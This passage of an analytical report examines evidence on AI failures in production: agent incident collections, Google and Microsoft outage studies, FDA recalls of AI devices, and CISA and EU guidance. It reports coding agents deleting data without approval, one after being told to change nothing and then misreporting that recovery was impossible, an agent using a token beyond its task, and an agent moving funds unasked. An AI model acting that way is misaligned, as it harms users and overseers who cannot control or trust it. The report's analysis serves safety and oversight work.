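Halamish and Tokarev (2026), researchers at the data-security vendor Cyera, collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 for *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. The records came from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, safety research, the security press, and online threads about failures in live systems. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases of damage by AI agents that were relevant to businesses. In 188 of them, an agent directly harmed an organisation without any outside attacker.

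| Kind of incident | Cases |
|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 |
| Weak access controls, bypassed safeguards or extra privileges | 59 |
| Service outages and physical disruption | 30 |
| Silently wrong records or results | 23 |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 |
| Money lost or wasted | 19 |

The categories add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Some incidents may belong to two categories, but Halamish and Tokarev do not explain the difference. Deletion is the largest category. Coding agents made most of the deletions, and nobody had to approve them, so PocketOS's loss looks typical of the agent failures that become public.

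Several of the examples are doubtful. The exposure of 3.7 million customer records from an AI customer-service system at Sears seems to have been caused by a publicly accessible database, not by anything an agent did. The example of a silent error is a scenario from a report on deceptive agents, with no named company. Three supposedly separate incidents each involve an agent stuck in a loop and a $47,000 bill, so the collection may count one event more than once. Halamish and Tokarev write that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although Railway had recovered it a month before they published.

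Cyera found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a steep rise from December, which it links to the spread of coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor's agent mode. It also believes that companies under-report leaked secrets and excessive permissions, because they can quietly reverse a change that did no visible damage. That is plausible, but Cyera has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they underestimate the danger. The article describes fewer than 20 of the cases, so readers cannot use it to check the count.

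### Incidents outside software companies

People who do not run software companies have had similar accidents, though the evidence is usually weaker. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying out the service, after he had told it not to change anything. The agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. This case is better supported than most because Replit's chief executive publicly acknowledged the deletion.

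William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude on 4 November 2026 to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes. According to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026), he came back from lunch to find that his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law were gone. He recovered them from Dropbox, which stores earlier versions of files where Claude could not reach them.

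This account comes from Baude, and the Claude model he used and how it got access to his files are not public. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes the agent as admitting to "my own carelessness". That admission, like the confession from PocketOS's agent, is weak evidence of why the agent deleted anything.

The evidence for a larger deletion in September 2026 is even weaker. According to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer later removed the post, and nobody has independently verified the claim.

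The mechanism is at least believable. Cross reports that the developer had told the agent to change only a copy of the project, and blames the loss on a Windows directory junction, which looks like an ordinary folder but points to one stored elsewhere. If the copy contained a junction to the original, a command to empty the copy could have emptied the original too. The agent could have followed the instruction as it understood it and still destroyed the files. The agent reportedly also erased the project's local Git history, which it could access, unlike Baude's Dropbox versions.

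An agent can also take an unauthorised action without deleting anything. Halamish and Tokarev describe a bug report from a user who had asked Claude Code to close one cryptocurrency position. The agent wrote and ran code that moved about 1,446 USDT (a digital currency designed to track the dollar) from the user's ordinary wallet to a futures trading wallet, nearly the whole available balance. The money stayed in the user's own accounts, so the transfer itself was not a loss. This case also relies on one person's report.

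Baude, Lemkin and the two unnamed users chose to publish their accidents. Other people may have had the same accidents and restored their files without reporting them. The press would probably not have covered Baude's story if Claude had only misnumbered the pages.

### How often the machine learning is at fault

A company's internal records are better evidence of causes than press reports because they also include faults too dull for the press to cover. In their conference talk *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) drew on almost 15 years of experience to examine outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. A pipeline is a chain of programs that prepares data, trains models on it and puts the models into use. Papasian and Underwood classified each outage by whether it centred on machine learning and by whether it arose because the work was distributed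 over many machines. Most outages did not centre on machine learning.

Their abstract gives no figures, but two later accounts do. According to *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), notes for a Stanford course, 60 of the 96 failures had causes not directly related to machine learning, and the other 36 (37.5%) had causes that were. McGlohon, another Google engineer, gives 30% as "inherent to ML" and 40% as inherent to distributed systems in the talk *Demystifying ML in Production* (2021).

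The difference may come from the wording. If a program combines two sources of data incorrectly before training, the mistake harms the model, but it could also spoil an ordinary sales report. Someone could call that fault related to machine learning but not inherent to it. By either count, machine learning accounted for roughly a third of the outages.

McGlohon lists the usual causes as inadequately checked releases, overload or poor load balancing, and unexpected interactions between systems. Cloudflare's oversized feature file and Anthropic's misrouted requests both fit this list. In that respect they look like typical failures, because the software around the models failed while the models still worked.

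The Google figures may understate the machine-learning share, because outage records can leave out models that slowly got worse. The Stanford notes therefore describe faults specific to machine learning as less common but potentially more dangerous. They also describe the opposite error, since much of what looks like a data shift on a monitoring chart is an internal bug, such as a missing value that a program filled in wrongly.

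Google's pipeline also predates today's language-model services. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, studied such services at Microsoft, including the one that gives businesses access to OpenAI's GPT models. They searched Microsoft's internal incident system by service name and by title words such as "GPT", and found hundreds of thousands of related incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. To study causes, they selected severe incidents that had a detailed explanation and were not false alarms. Two researchers sorted the selected incidents by hand and agreed closely. The paper omits exact counts because of Microsoft's policy.

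| Main cause | Share of the severe incidents |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as worn-out processors or network failures | 27.2% |
| Configuration mistakes, conflicts and gaps | 24.5% |
| Bugs in the code | 21.5% |
| Incorrect use by customers | 14.1% |
| Operators' errors, such as using expired credentials | 12.7% |

This table lists no flaws in what a model learned because the researchers had no category for them. If a model misunderstood a reasonable request, they had to put the incident under another heading. Engineers sometimes responded to unexpected output by advising customers to change their prompts, treating the problem as incorrect use.

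Bad output was the main symptom in only 14.5% of the severe incidents, compared with 49.8% for slow or unavailable services and 35.7% for failed deployments. Bad output did not always come from the model, since a faulty graphics processor could produce gibberish. Counting only severe incidents probably lowers the share of bad output, because a slight loss of quality for many customers is less likely to be treated as an emergency than a service that stops responding.

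### Faults that automatic monitoring missed

Engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents at Microsoft, and automatic monitors found the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. The monitors for generative AI also had a higher rate of false alarms, 11.0% compared with 3.8%, and making them more sensitive would have raised it further.

Chen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to immature services. About 46% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. Such monitors measure things like response times and failed requests, so users often had to report bad output. Users were also the first to notice most of the quality problems at Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that those companies' experience was not unusual.

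Generative AI incidents also took about 70% longer on average to bring under control, partly because the same symptom can have several causes. A strange answer may come from broken hardware, a wrong setting, a bug or the customer's own request, and engineers have to rule these out one by one.

Engineers ended only 7.6% of the severe incidents by changing code, although bugs had caused 21.5% of them. They more often improvised a fix or restored an earlier version, because writing and releasing new code takes longer. This gets customers working again sooner, but the underlying fault may remain after the incident is closed.

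The data end in February 2024, before coding agents became common, and cover only Microsoft. Its monitoring may have improved since then, and other companies' monitoring may have been better or worse to begin with.

### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

The FDA publishes both a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has cleared and a database of recalls, so researchers can also count the devices that had no recorded problem. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in November 2024 and found that 60 of 950 devices (6.3%) had at least one recall. These 60 accounted for 182 recall events, because a device could have several recalls and a recall that covered several devices counted once for each.

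Manufacturers attributed 109 of the 182 events to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost functions. Another 14 involved physical hazards and 13 biochemical ones, which probably had little to do with AI. Because the categories describe the whole device, even a measurement error may have come from a sensor rather than the model, so the total is not a count of AI failures.

About 43% of the recall events happened within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all devices that reached the market by the same route. Some of this is expected, because a device cleared ten months ago can only have had an early recall. Lee and colleagues also estimated recall rates in a way that allows for how long each device had been on the market. By that measure, 3.4% of devices had a first recall in the first year, another 3.1% over the next two years, and 1.7% over the two after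 that. The risk therefore does seem to be highest in the first year, when better testing before sale is most likely to have helped.

**Clinical validation.** Nearly all the devices reached the market through 510(k) clearance, the FDA's usual route for devices similar to ones already on sale, which does not require manufacturers to test them prospectively on people. Lee and colleagues checked whether the FDA's summary for each device reported a prospective trial, a test on existing data or no clinical validation. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times higher for devices with no reported validation, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 4.7. For example, if 4% of devices with reported validation were recalled, this would mean that about 10% of the others were.

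This comparison accounts for manufacturer type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before or after 2020, but not for how widely hospitals used each device. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch quickly. A simpler explanation is that their devices are in more hospitals, where more people can discover a fault. If devices without validation were also more widely used, that would explain some of their link with recalls.

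A second study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, covered 903 AI-enabled devices and also found more recalls among those missing information on clinical studies. The two samples probably overlap heavily, so this support is only partly independent. A spokesperson for the US health department, which includes the FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" Lee and colleagues' numbers, although these come from the FDA's public records.

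The link with missing validation seems real but may be smaller than the headline figure. It would also fit the case of the sepsis alarms, whose accuracy varied so much between hospitals that a developer could not predict it from its own test data.

Recall data leave out many failures. Lee and colleagues excluded software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so their data would not include a model corrected in a routine update. A hospital also doesn't create a recall when it switches off a tool, as Michigan did with Epic's sepsis alarm.

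### Why none of this gives a failure rate

To calculate how often AI systems fail, one would divide the number of failures by the number of uses. Public collections contain only reported failures, which depend on three unknown quantities:

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures that people report

As a hypothetical example, suppose people give agents one million tasks in a month, 1 task in 10,000 causes damage, and 3% of those cases are reported publicly. That makes 3 reports. A year later, people give agents five million tasks a month, and 6% of the cases are reported, perhaps because the press has become interested. There are now 30 reports a month, ten times as many, although the agents are as reliable as before.

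Any of the three quantities could explain the steep rise in Cyera's cases. At Microsoft, generative AI incidents grew nearly tenfold after the release of GPT-4, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the millions of new users. Growth in users seems the most likely main explanation for agents too, but the collections are not enough to confirm it.

Most reporting is voluntary, and a deleted database makes a more dramatic story than slightly worse predictions. Cyera's collection contains 65 deletions and 23 silent errors. If 1 in 20 deletions became public but only 1 in 200 silent errors did, the actual totals would be 1,300 deletions and 4,600 silent errors.

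The recall study comes closest to giving a failure rate because it includes devices without recalls, but it counts devices rather than uses. One device may have analysed a few hundred scans and another several million. A patient therefore cannot tell from the 6.3% share of recalled devices how likely a wrong result is. Google and Microsoft presumably know how many jobs or requests their systems handled, but the published studies do not report these numbers.

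The collections also don't separately count failures in conditions outside a model's training. Cyera's categories mostly describe the damage, and Microsoft's describe the part that broke. Google's machine-learning category and the diagnostic errors in the recall data may include such failures along with others. The collections therefore support the view that excessive access and faulty changes are common causes of trouble, but they don't show how common failures in unfamiliar conditions are.

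GAO found that none of the 17 official US risk assessments for critical infrastructure measured both how likely a harm was and how large it would be, so no agency could fully match its safeguards to its risks. The agencies had only 90 days, and the first official template did not ask for everything they needed. But more time might not have solved the problem, because a sound estimate of likelihood requires data on how often systems fail in use.

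Developers of AI agents could produce such data from their own logs. A company could take a random sample of 10,000 agent tasks and check how many included a destructive action that the user had not wanted. If it found 5, the estimated rate would be 0.05%, with a plausible range of about 0.02% to 0.12%. Reviewers would have to read users' sessions, which raises privacy problems, and would sometimes have to guess what the user had wanted. Even a rough estimate would be better evidence of how often agents cause damage than any number of news reports.

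## How the cases compare, and what published guidance would have changed

The first table compares how the seven failures happened, and the second compares how people discovered and repaired them. For language models, both tables use Anthropic's three faults of August 2025.

| Case | When the flaw entered | What triggered the failure | Check that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | When Crane created an account-wide token | An agent met a login error and chose to delete a volume | Railway's system confirmed that the token was valid |
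| AWS Cost Explorer | When agents received their operators' permissions | An agent chose to delete and recreate a live environment | Probably only AWS's permission check |
| Waymo | Earlier, as a wrong priority between two driving rules | The August 2025 release changed the software's predictions | Waymo's release tests, which it has not described |
| Weather models | In training | A storm or record beyond the training data | Average accuracy across all weather |
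| Sepsis alarm | In development, then adoption without local tests | New hospitals, then COVID-19 | Epic's own test on 405,000 encounters |
| Cloudflare | Earlier, as an unwritten assumption in a query | A change to database permissions | None before the file went out |
| Claude | Partly earlier, mostly in August 2025 | Changes to routing and word selection | Standard tests, staff trials and a small first release |

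| Case | Who noticed first | How long it took | Could people undo the harm? | Did the repair hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Crane | Under ten minutes | Yes, after two days | For deleted volumes, but not wiped ones |
| AWS Cost Explorer | Not public | Not public | Apparently, after 13 hours | Not public |
| Waymo | Probably outsiders | Up to two months until Waymo found the cause | Nobody was hurt, but an injury could be permanent | Disputed |
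| Weather models | Researchers | No live failure to time | Not after a missed warning | Better for heat than for peak winds |
| Sepsis alarm | Researchers for accuracy, nurses for excess alerts | About three years, and three to four weeks | Not for patients treated too late | The new version is better, but many hospitals kept the old one |
| Cloudflare | An automated test | Three minutes, then two hours to find the cause | Yes, within hours | Apparently, but without a public test |
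| Claude | Users | Days for users, about three weeks for Anthropic | Only for future answers | For these faults, but new ones followed in 2026 |

In six of the cases and one of the three Claude faults, the flaw existed before anything went wrong. Reversing the latest change can stop such a failure but leaves the flaw in place. If Cloudflare's engineers had withdrawn the new database permission without fixing the query, it would have failed again the next time someone made a similar change.

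Most of the checks that passed were working properly but measured too little, so running them more often would not have helped. For example, a valid token can authorize a deletion that makes no sense, and a model with a good average score can still fail to forecast a record storm.

People noticed within minutes when something stopped working, but took weeks or years to notice when a system gave worse results. The slow cases include the sepsis alarm and Waymo's cars, the only two cases that could have permanently harmed a person. PocketOS and Cloudflare could recover because a good copy of the data or file survived.

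Several repairs fixed the exact fault that had occurred but left a similar one unfixed. Railway protected deleted volumes but not wiped ones, and a Waymo car with the corrected software still passed a bus after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer.

### Whether AI failures are distinctive

The Australian Cyber Security Centre calls AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and advises organisations to manage them within their existing security frameworks. Cloudflare's outage fits this view best, because any program that read the oversized file could have crashed. Waymo's conflicting rules and Anthropic's misrouted requests are also familiar kinds of software fault.

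*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) supports the same view with an account of a financial company's live system, in which agents checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The agents settled about four in five cases on the same day, where manual checks had taken several days. Internal audits, not simulated attacks, found the most serious problems. An outdated policy was still in the agents' document store, so they kept demanding extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. The agents also had far more access than any single task required. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu helped build the system, so their account has the same strengths and weaknesses as a company's post-mortem.

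Other official bodies treat AI as different. Guda and colleagues note that the main US guidance on how banks should manage their models, revised in April 2026, excludes generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The Australian Cyber Security Centre itself warns that rules designed for people do not always work for agents. The financial company's access reviews, for example, were designed for employees with job descriptions, which agents do not have.

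One way to test the two views is to imagine a fixed program or a person in the AI system's place. A fixed program would not have looked for another token after PocketOS's login error, or decided by itself to rebuild Amazon's environment. These two cases are the best evidence that improvised actions are a new problem. But a Railway customer had already lost data by sending the same kind of deletion request, apparently without an agent. Improvisation led PocketOS's agent to send its request, which did so much damage because Railway deleted the data immediately.

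The weather models are the strongest example of unclear limits of competence, because a forecast can look plausible even when the storm is beyond what the model has learned. The sepsis alarm is weaker evidence, because its first version added up weighted risk factors, a statistical method much older than today's AI, and because a paper checklist that counted fever would also have raised too many alarms in April 2020.

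Claude's faults are the best evidence that AI can lose quality silently. An invoice total can be checked against the correct value, but a question can have many good answers, so one poor answer is little evidence of a fault. Ordinary software can also fail silently, as Cloudflare's old proxy did when it gave every visitor a score of zero.

AI mainly affected how these failures started and how long they stayed hidden, while ordinary decisions about access, rollout and backups largely determined how much damage they did. The weather models are the main exception, because limiting their access or releasing them gradually would not have added the missing storms to their training data.

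### Guidance for industrial control systems

CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology with seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Operational technology means programmable systems that control physical equipment, such as pumps and generators.

Drift can begin when a factory changes its production process. CISA advises operators to define safe limits for each device, watch for results outside them, and decide in advance when poor performance should return control to a system without AI. Operators should also know how many false alarms to expect for each true one. The hospitals that adopted Epic's sepsis alarm needed this number, because most of its alerts at Michigan were false.

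Old equipment often lacks standard data formats, which makes interoperability defects more likely. An AI system may also respond too slowly for the machine it serves, even if its answers are correct. CISA recommends testing for both problems, first in simple simulations that engineers can repeat quickly, then on realistic equipment outside production, and only then in the live plant. It also prefers designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system, so the AI system has no permanent connection into the plant's network.

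CISA wants a person involved before AI changes how equipment runs, and warns that problems can grow before an operator notices them. Staff should learn to check an AI system's output by other means, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. They also need to practise running the plant without AI, because the recommended fallback is conventional automation or manual control, which offers little protection if nobody remembers how to use it.

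CISA's strongest warning is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because they can invent plausible but false information. Models have improved quickly, but a lower average error rate would not fully answer this objection. A plant's operator also needs to know how often a model fails in rare emergencies, and there are few real emergencies to test it on. None of the seven cases is known to involve a language model controlling industrial equipment, so none tests the warning directly.

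The guidance is less precise about how well a system must perform. In its fictional example, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but requires only that false alarms be "rare" and detection "reliable". A model could meet both numerical targets and still miss the most dangerous failures.

### Guidance for AI agents

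CISA (2026) announced the guidance on AI agents on 1 May, a week after PocketOS lost its database. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, its first listed author, advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to value reversibility and containment above efficiency.

Its broadest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This would have ruled out letting an agent repair a service that AWS customers were using. It might not have protected PocketOS, because routine work in a test environment looks low-risk. The danger came from what the agent could access, which a description of the task would not have shown.

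The table gives a rough judgement of how the main recommendations in the two documents would have affected the seven cases. The judgements on AWS are the least certain because they rely on press reports.

| Recommendation | Probably prevented | Shortened or reduced | Left unchanged, or uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived permissions | PocketOS, AWS | None | The other five |
| Human approval of irreversible actions | PocketOS and AWS, if the person refused | None | The other five |
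| Testing in stages before live use | Cloudflare | Sepsis alarm, weather models | PocketOS, AWS, Waymo, Claude |
| Gradual release with rollback | None | Cloudflare | The other six |
| Monitoring against set limits | None | Sepsis alarm, Waymo, Claude | PocketOS, AWS, Cloudflare, weather models |
| A safe fallback | Cloudflare | Weather models, Waymo | PocketOS, AWS, sepsis alarm, Claude |
| Reversible actions | None | PocketOS, perhaps AWS | The other five |

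**Permissions.** The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends limiting an agent to the exact resources, operations and times that its task needs. Credentials should expire when the task ends, and the agent should not be able to extend its own access. PocketOS's agent in effect extended its access when it took a token from an unrelated file. Preventing this would have required Railway to offer tokens limited to particular actions, PocketOS to choose one, and Cursor to stop its agent from reading files outside its task.

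Least privilege would not have helped Cloudflare, whose outage began while engineers were making database permissions more precise. Tightening access is usually worthwhile, but the change needs testing because other programs may depend on the old permissions.

**Approval.** The centre says that the designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. It specifically includes deleting critical records among them, which covers PocketOS's case. But the person can be wrong, as Waymo's remote worker was in January.

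**Testing.** Cloudflare could have tested the permission change together with the job that built the feature file, and seen the longer file before any customer received it. Silent trials would have exposed the weaknesses of the sepsis alarm, and tests on withheld storms those of the weather models, but the models would still have needed improvement. Staged tests might not have caught the Waymo and Claude faults, because Waymo and Anthropic did test their releases and the faults affected few journeys or requests.

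**Gradual release.** Waymo's August update took about four weeks to reach most of the fleet, but the slow release did not lead Waymo to stop it. As with OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o, a gradual release is of little use unless the company measures the actual fault, which in Waymo's case was illegally passing school buses.

**Monitoring** would have shortened the slow failures if someone had counted the sepsis alerts and separated Claude's results by server type. It would have come too late to help in the PocketOS case, and probably too late to help with a storm warning.

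**Fallback.** The centre wants agents to stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain. This might not have stopped PocketOS's agent, because it may not have treated its situation as uncertain. A fixed rule that an agent must stop after a login error would be more dependable, because it does not rely on the agent's judgement. CISA also advises operators to list every component that relies on an AI system. Such a list could have shown Cloudflare that its customers' login page depended on the same proxy as the bot filter.

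Delayed deletion would have saved PocketOS's data, but no similar measure can reverse the harm when a car hits a child or a patient receives antibiotics too late.

No recommendation helps in all seven cases. Narrow permissions and delayed deletion are the easiest recommendations to implement for agents, but they don't help when models make poor predictions. For those models, the most useful recommendation is to test under the conditions of actual use, which takes more work and has to continue after deployment.

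### Where the advice conflicts

CISA wants operators to update their models regularly with new data and to test each system in stages before it goes live. These aims conflict more when a fault is already causing harm, because testing delays the fix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault causes three harmful events a week and a fix is ready. Four weeks of testing would reduce the chance that the fix introduces a new fault from 10% to 2%, but the existing fault would cause 4 × 3 = 12 events in that time. If a new fault would cause 50 events, releasing the fix at once would add an average of (10% − 2%) × 50 = 4 events, which is fewer than 12, so immediate release is better. If a new fault would cause 500 events, the average rises to 40, and testing first is better.

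Operators can often avoid this choice by limiting the system while they test, as Waymo did when it restricted freeway driving and Michigan did when it switched off the sepsis alerts. Restoring a version that has already worked is usually safer than releasing new code in a hurry. Both options work less well for a system like Cloudflare's bot filter, which needs fresh data.

Human attention limits human oversight. CISA lists operators' mental load as a risk of AI because false alarms distract them and can lead to further mistakes, yet it also wants people involved in more decisions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests sorting an agent's actions by their likely harm and whether they can be reversed. Several agents could then approve actions of moderate risk, leaving people to review only the most serious. People would receive fewer approval requests, but agents built on the same model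 might make the same mistake.

Additional safeguards also make a system more complicated. Both documents warn that complexity causes failures, but the guidance on agents recommends several layers of controls and independent monitors. Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025, which began when engineers used an off switch, shows that a safeguard can itself be faulty. A company should probably prefer controls that make a harmful action impossible, such as a token that cannot delete anything, over controls that add a program to monitor the system.

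Stopping is not always safe either. An agent that edits files can stop when the right action is unclear, but a system that cools a chemical tank may have to keep running. CISA therefore asks for AI systems to fail without interrupting critical operations, which requires a working alternative as well as an off switch.

Finally, the centre recommends detailed logs of an agent's prompts, tool calls and internal reasoning. These would help explain what PocketOS's agent did before the deletion, but they may also contain private conversations. Anthropic's limits on reading such conversations slowed its diagnosis in 2025. Logging everything but restricting who can read it only partly resolves the conflict between diagnosis and privacy.

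### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act makes some of this advice compulsory for high-risk systems. These include AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in certain products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

**Robustness.** Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those from interacting with people or other systems. This would cover an interoperability defect like Cloudflare's if it occurred in a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers may meet the requirement with backups or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after release, providers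 must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) connects robustness with distribution shift. For example, a new X-ray machine may change how a hospital's images look and so reduce a model's accuracy. A sepsis alarm that affects which patients doctors test, and is then trained on the results, would create a feedback loop.

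**Oversight.** Guda and colleagues explain that providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with stronger oversight for more autonomous systems. Overseers must be able to halt the system. According to EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Assigning an employee who could see an agent's mistakes but not stop it would not satisfy these rules.

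**Monitoring after sale.** Providers must have a plan for monitoring their systems in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must also monitor the systems and pass relevant information to the provider. If they have reason to think that normal use presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. Michigan's decision to switch off its alarm in April 2020 resembles such a suspension, though EU law did not apply there.

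Most of these duties have not started to apply. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The change took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, only six days before the original date. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

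| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The date for providers' monitoring plans is less clear. The amendment postpones the sections on robustness, oversight and deployers' duties, but the monitoring article is in another chapter. However, that article covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment also postpones the rules that define them, so in practice the article probably takes effect on the same dates. The European Commission must publish guidance on the plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

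Systems already on the market before these dates, including new units of the same model, are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption spares companies from redesigning products that work, but it could also encourage them to keep outdated models. It may also leave maintenance defects outside the rules, since Anthropic's faults came from the software around its models, and it is doubtful whether changes to that software would count as significant design changes.

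Even when all the Act's rules are in force, its high-risk duties would cover few cases like these seven. A sepsis alarm sold in the EU as a medical device would probably count as high-risk. A general coding agent, a chatbot, a bot filter or a weather model usually would not, unless someone used it for a purpose the Act lists as high-risk. Cars come mainly under separate vehicle rules, which are to adopt similar requirements later. The Act therefore leaves the advice on permissions, testing and fallback voluntary for most of these systems.
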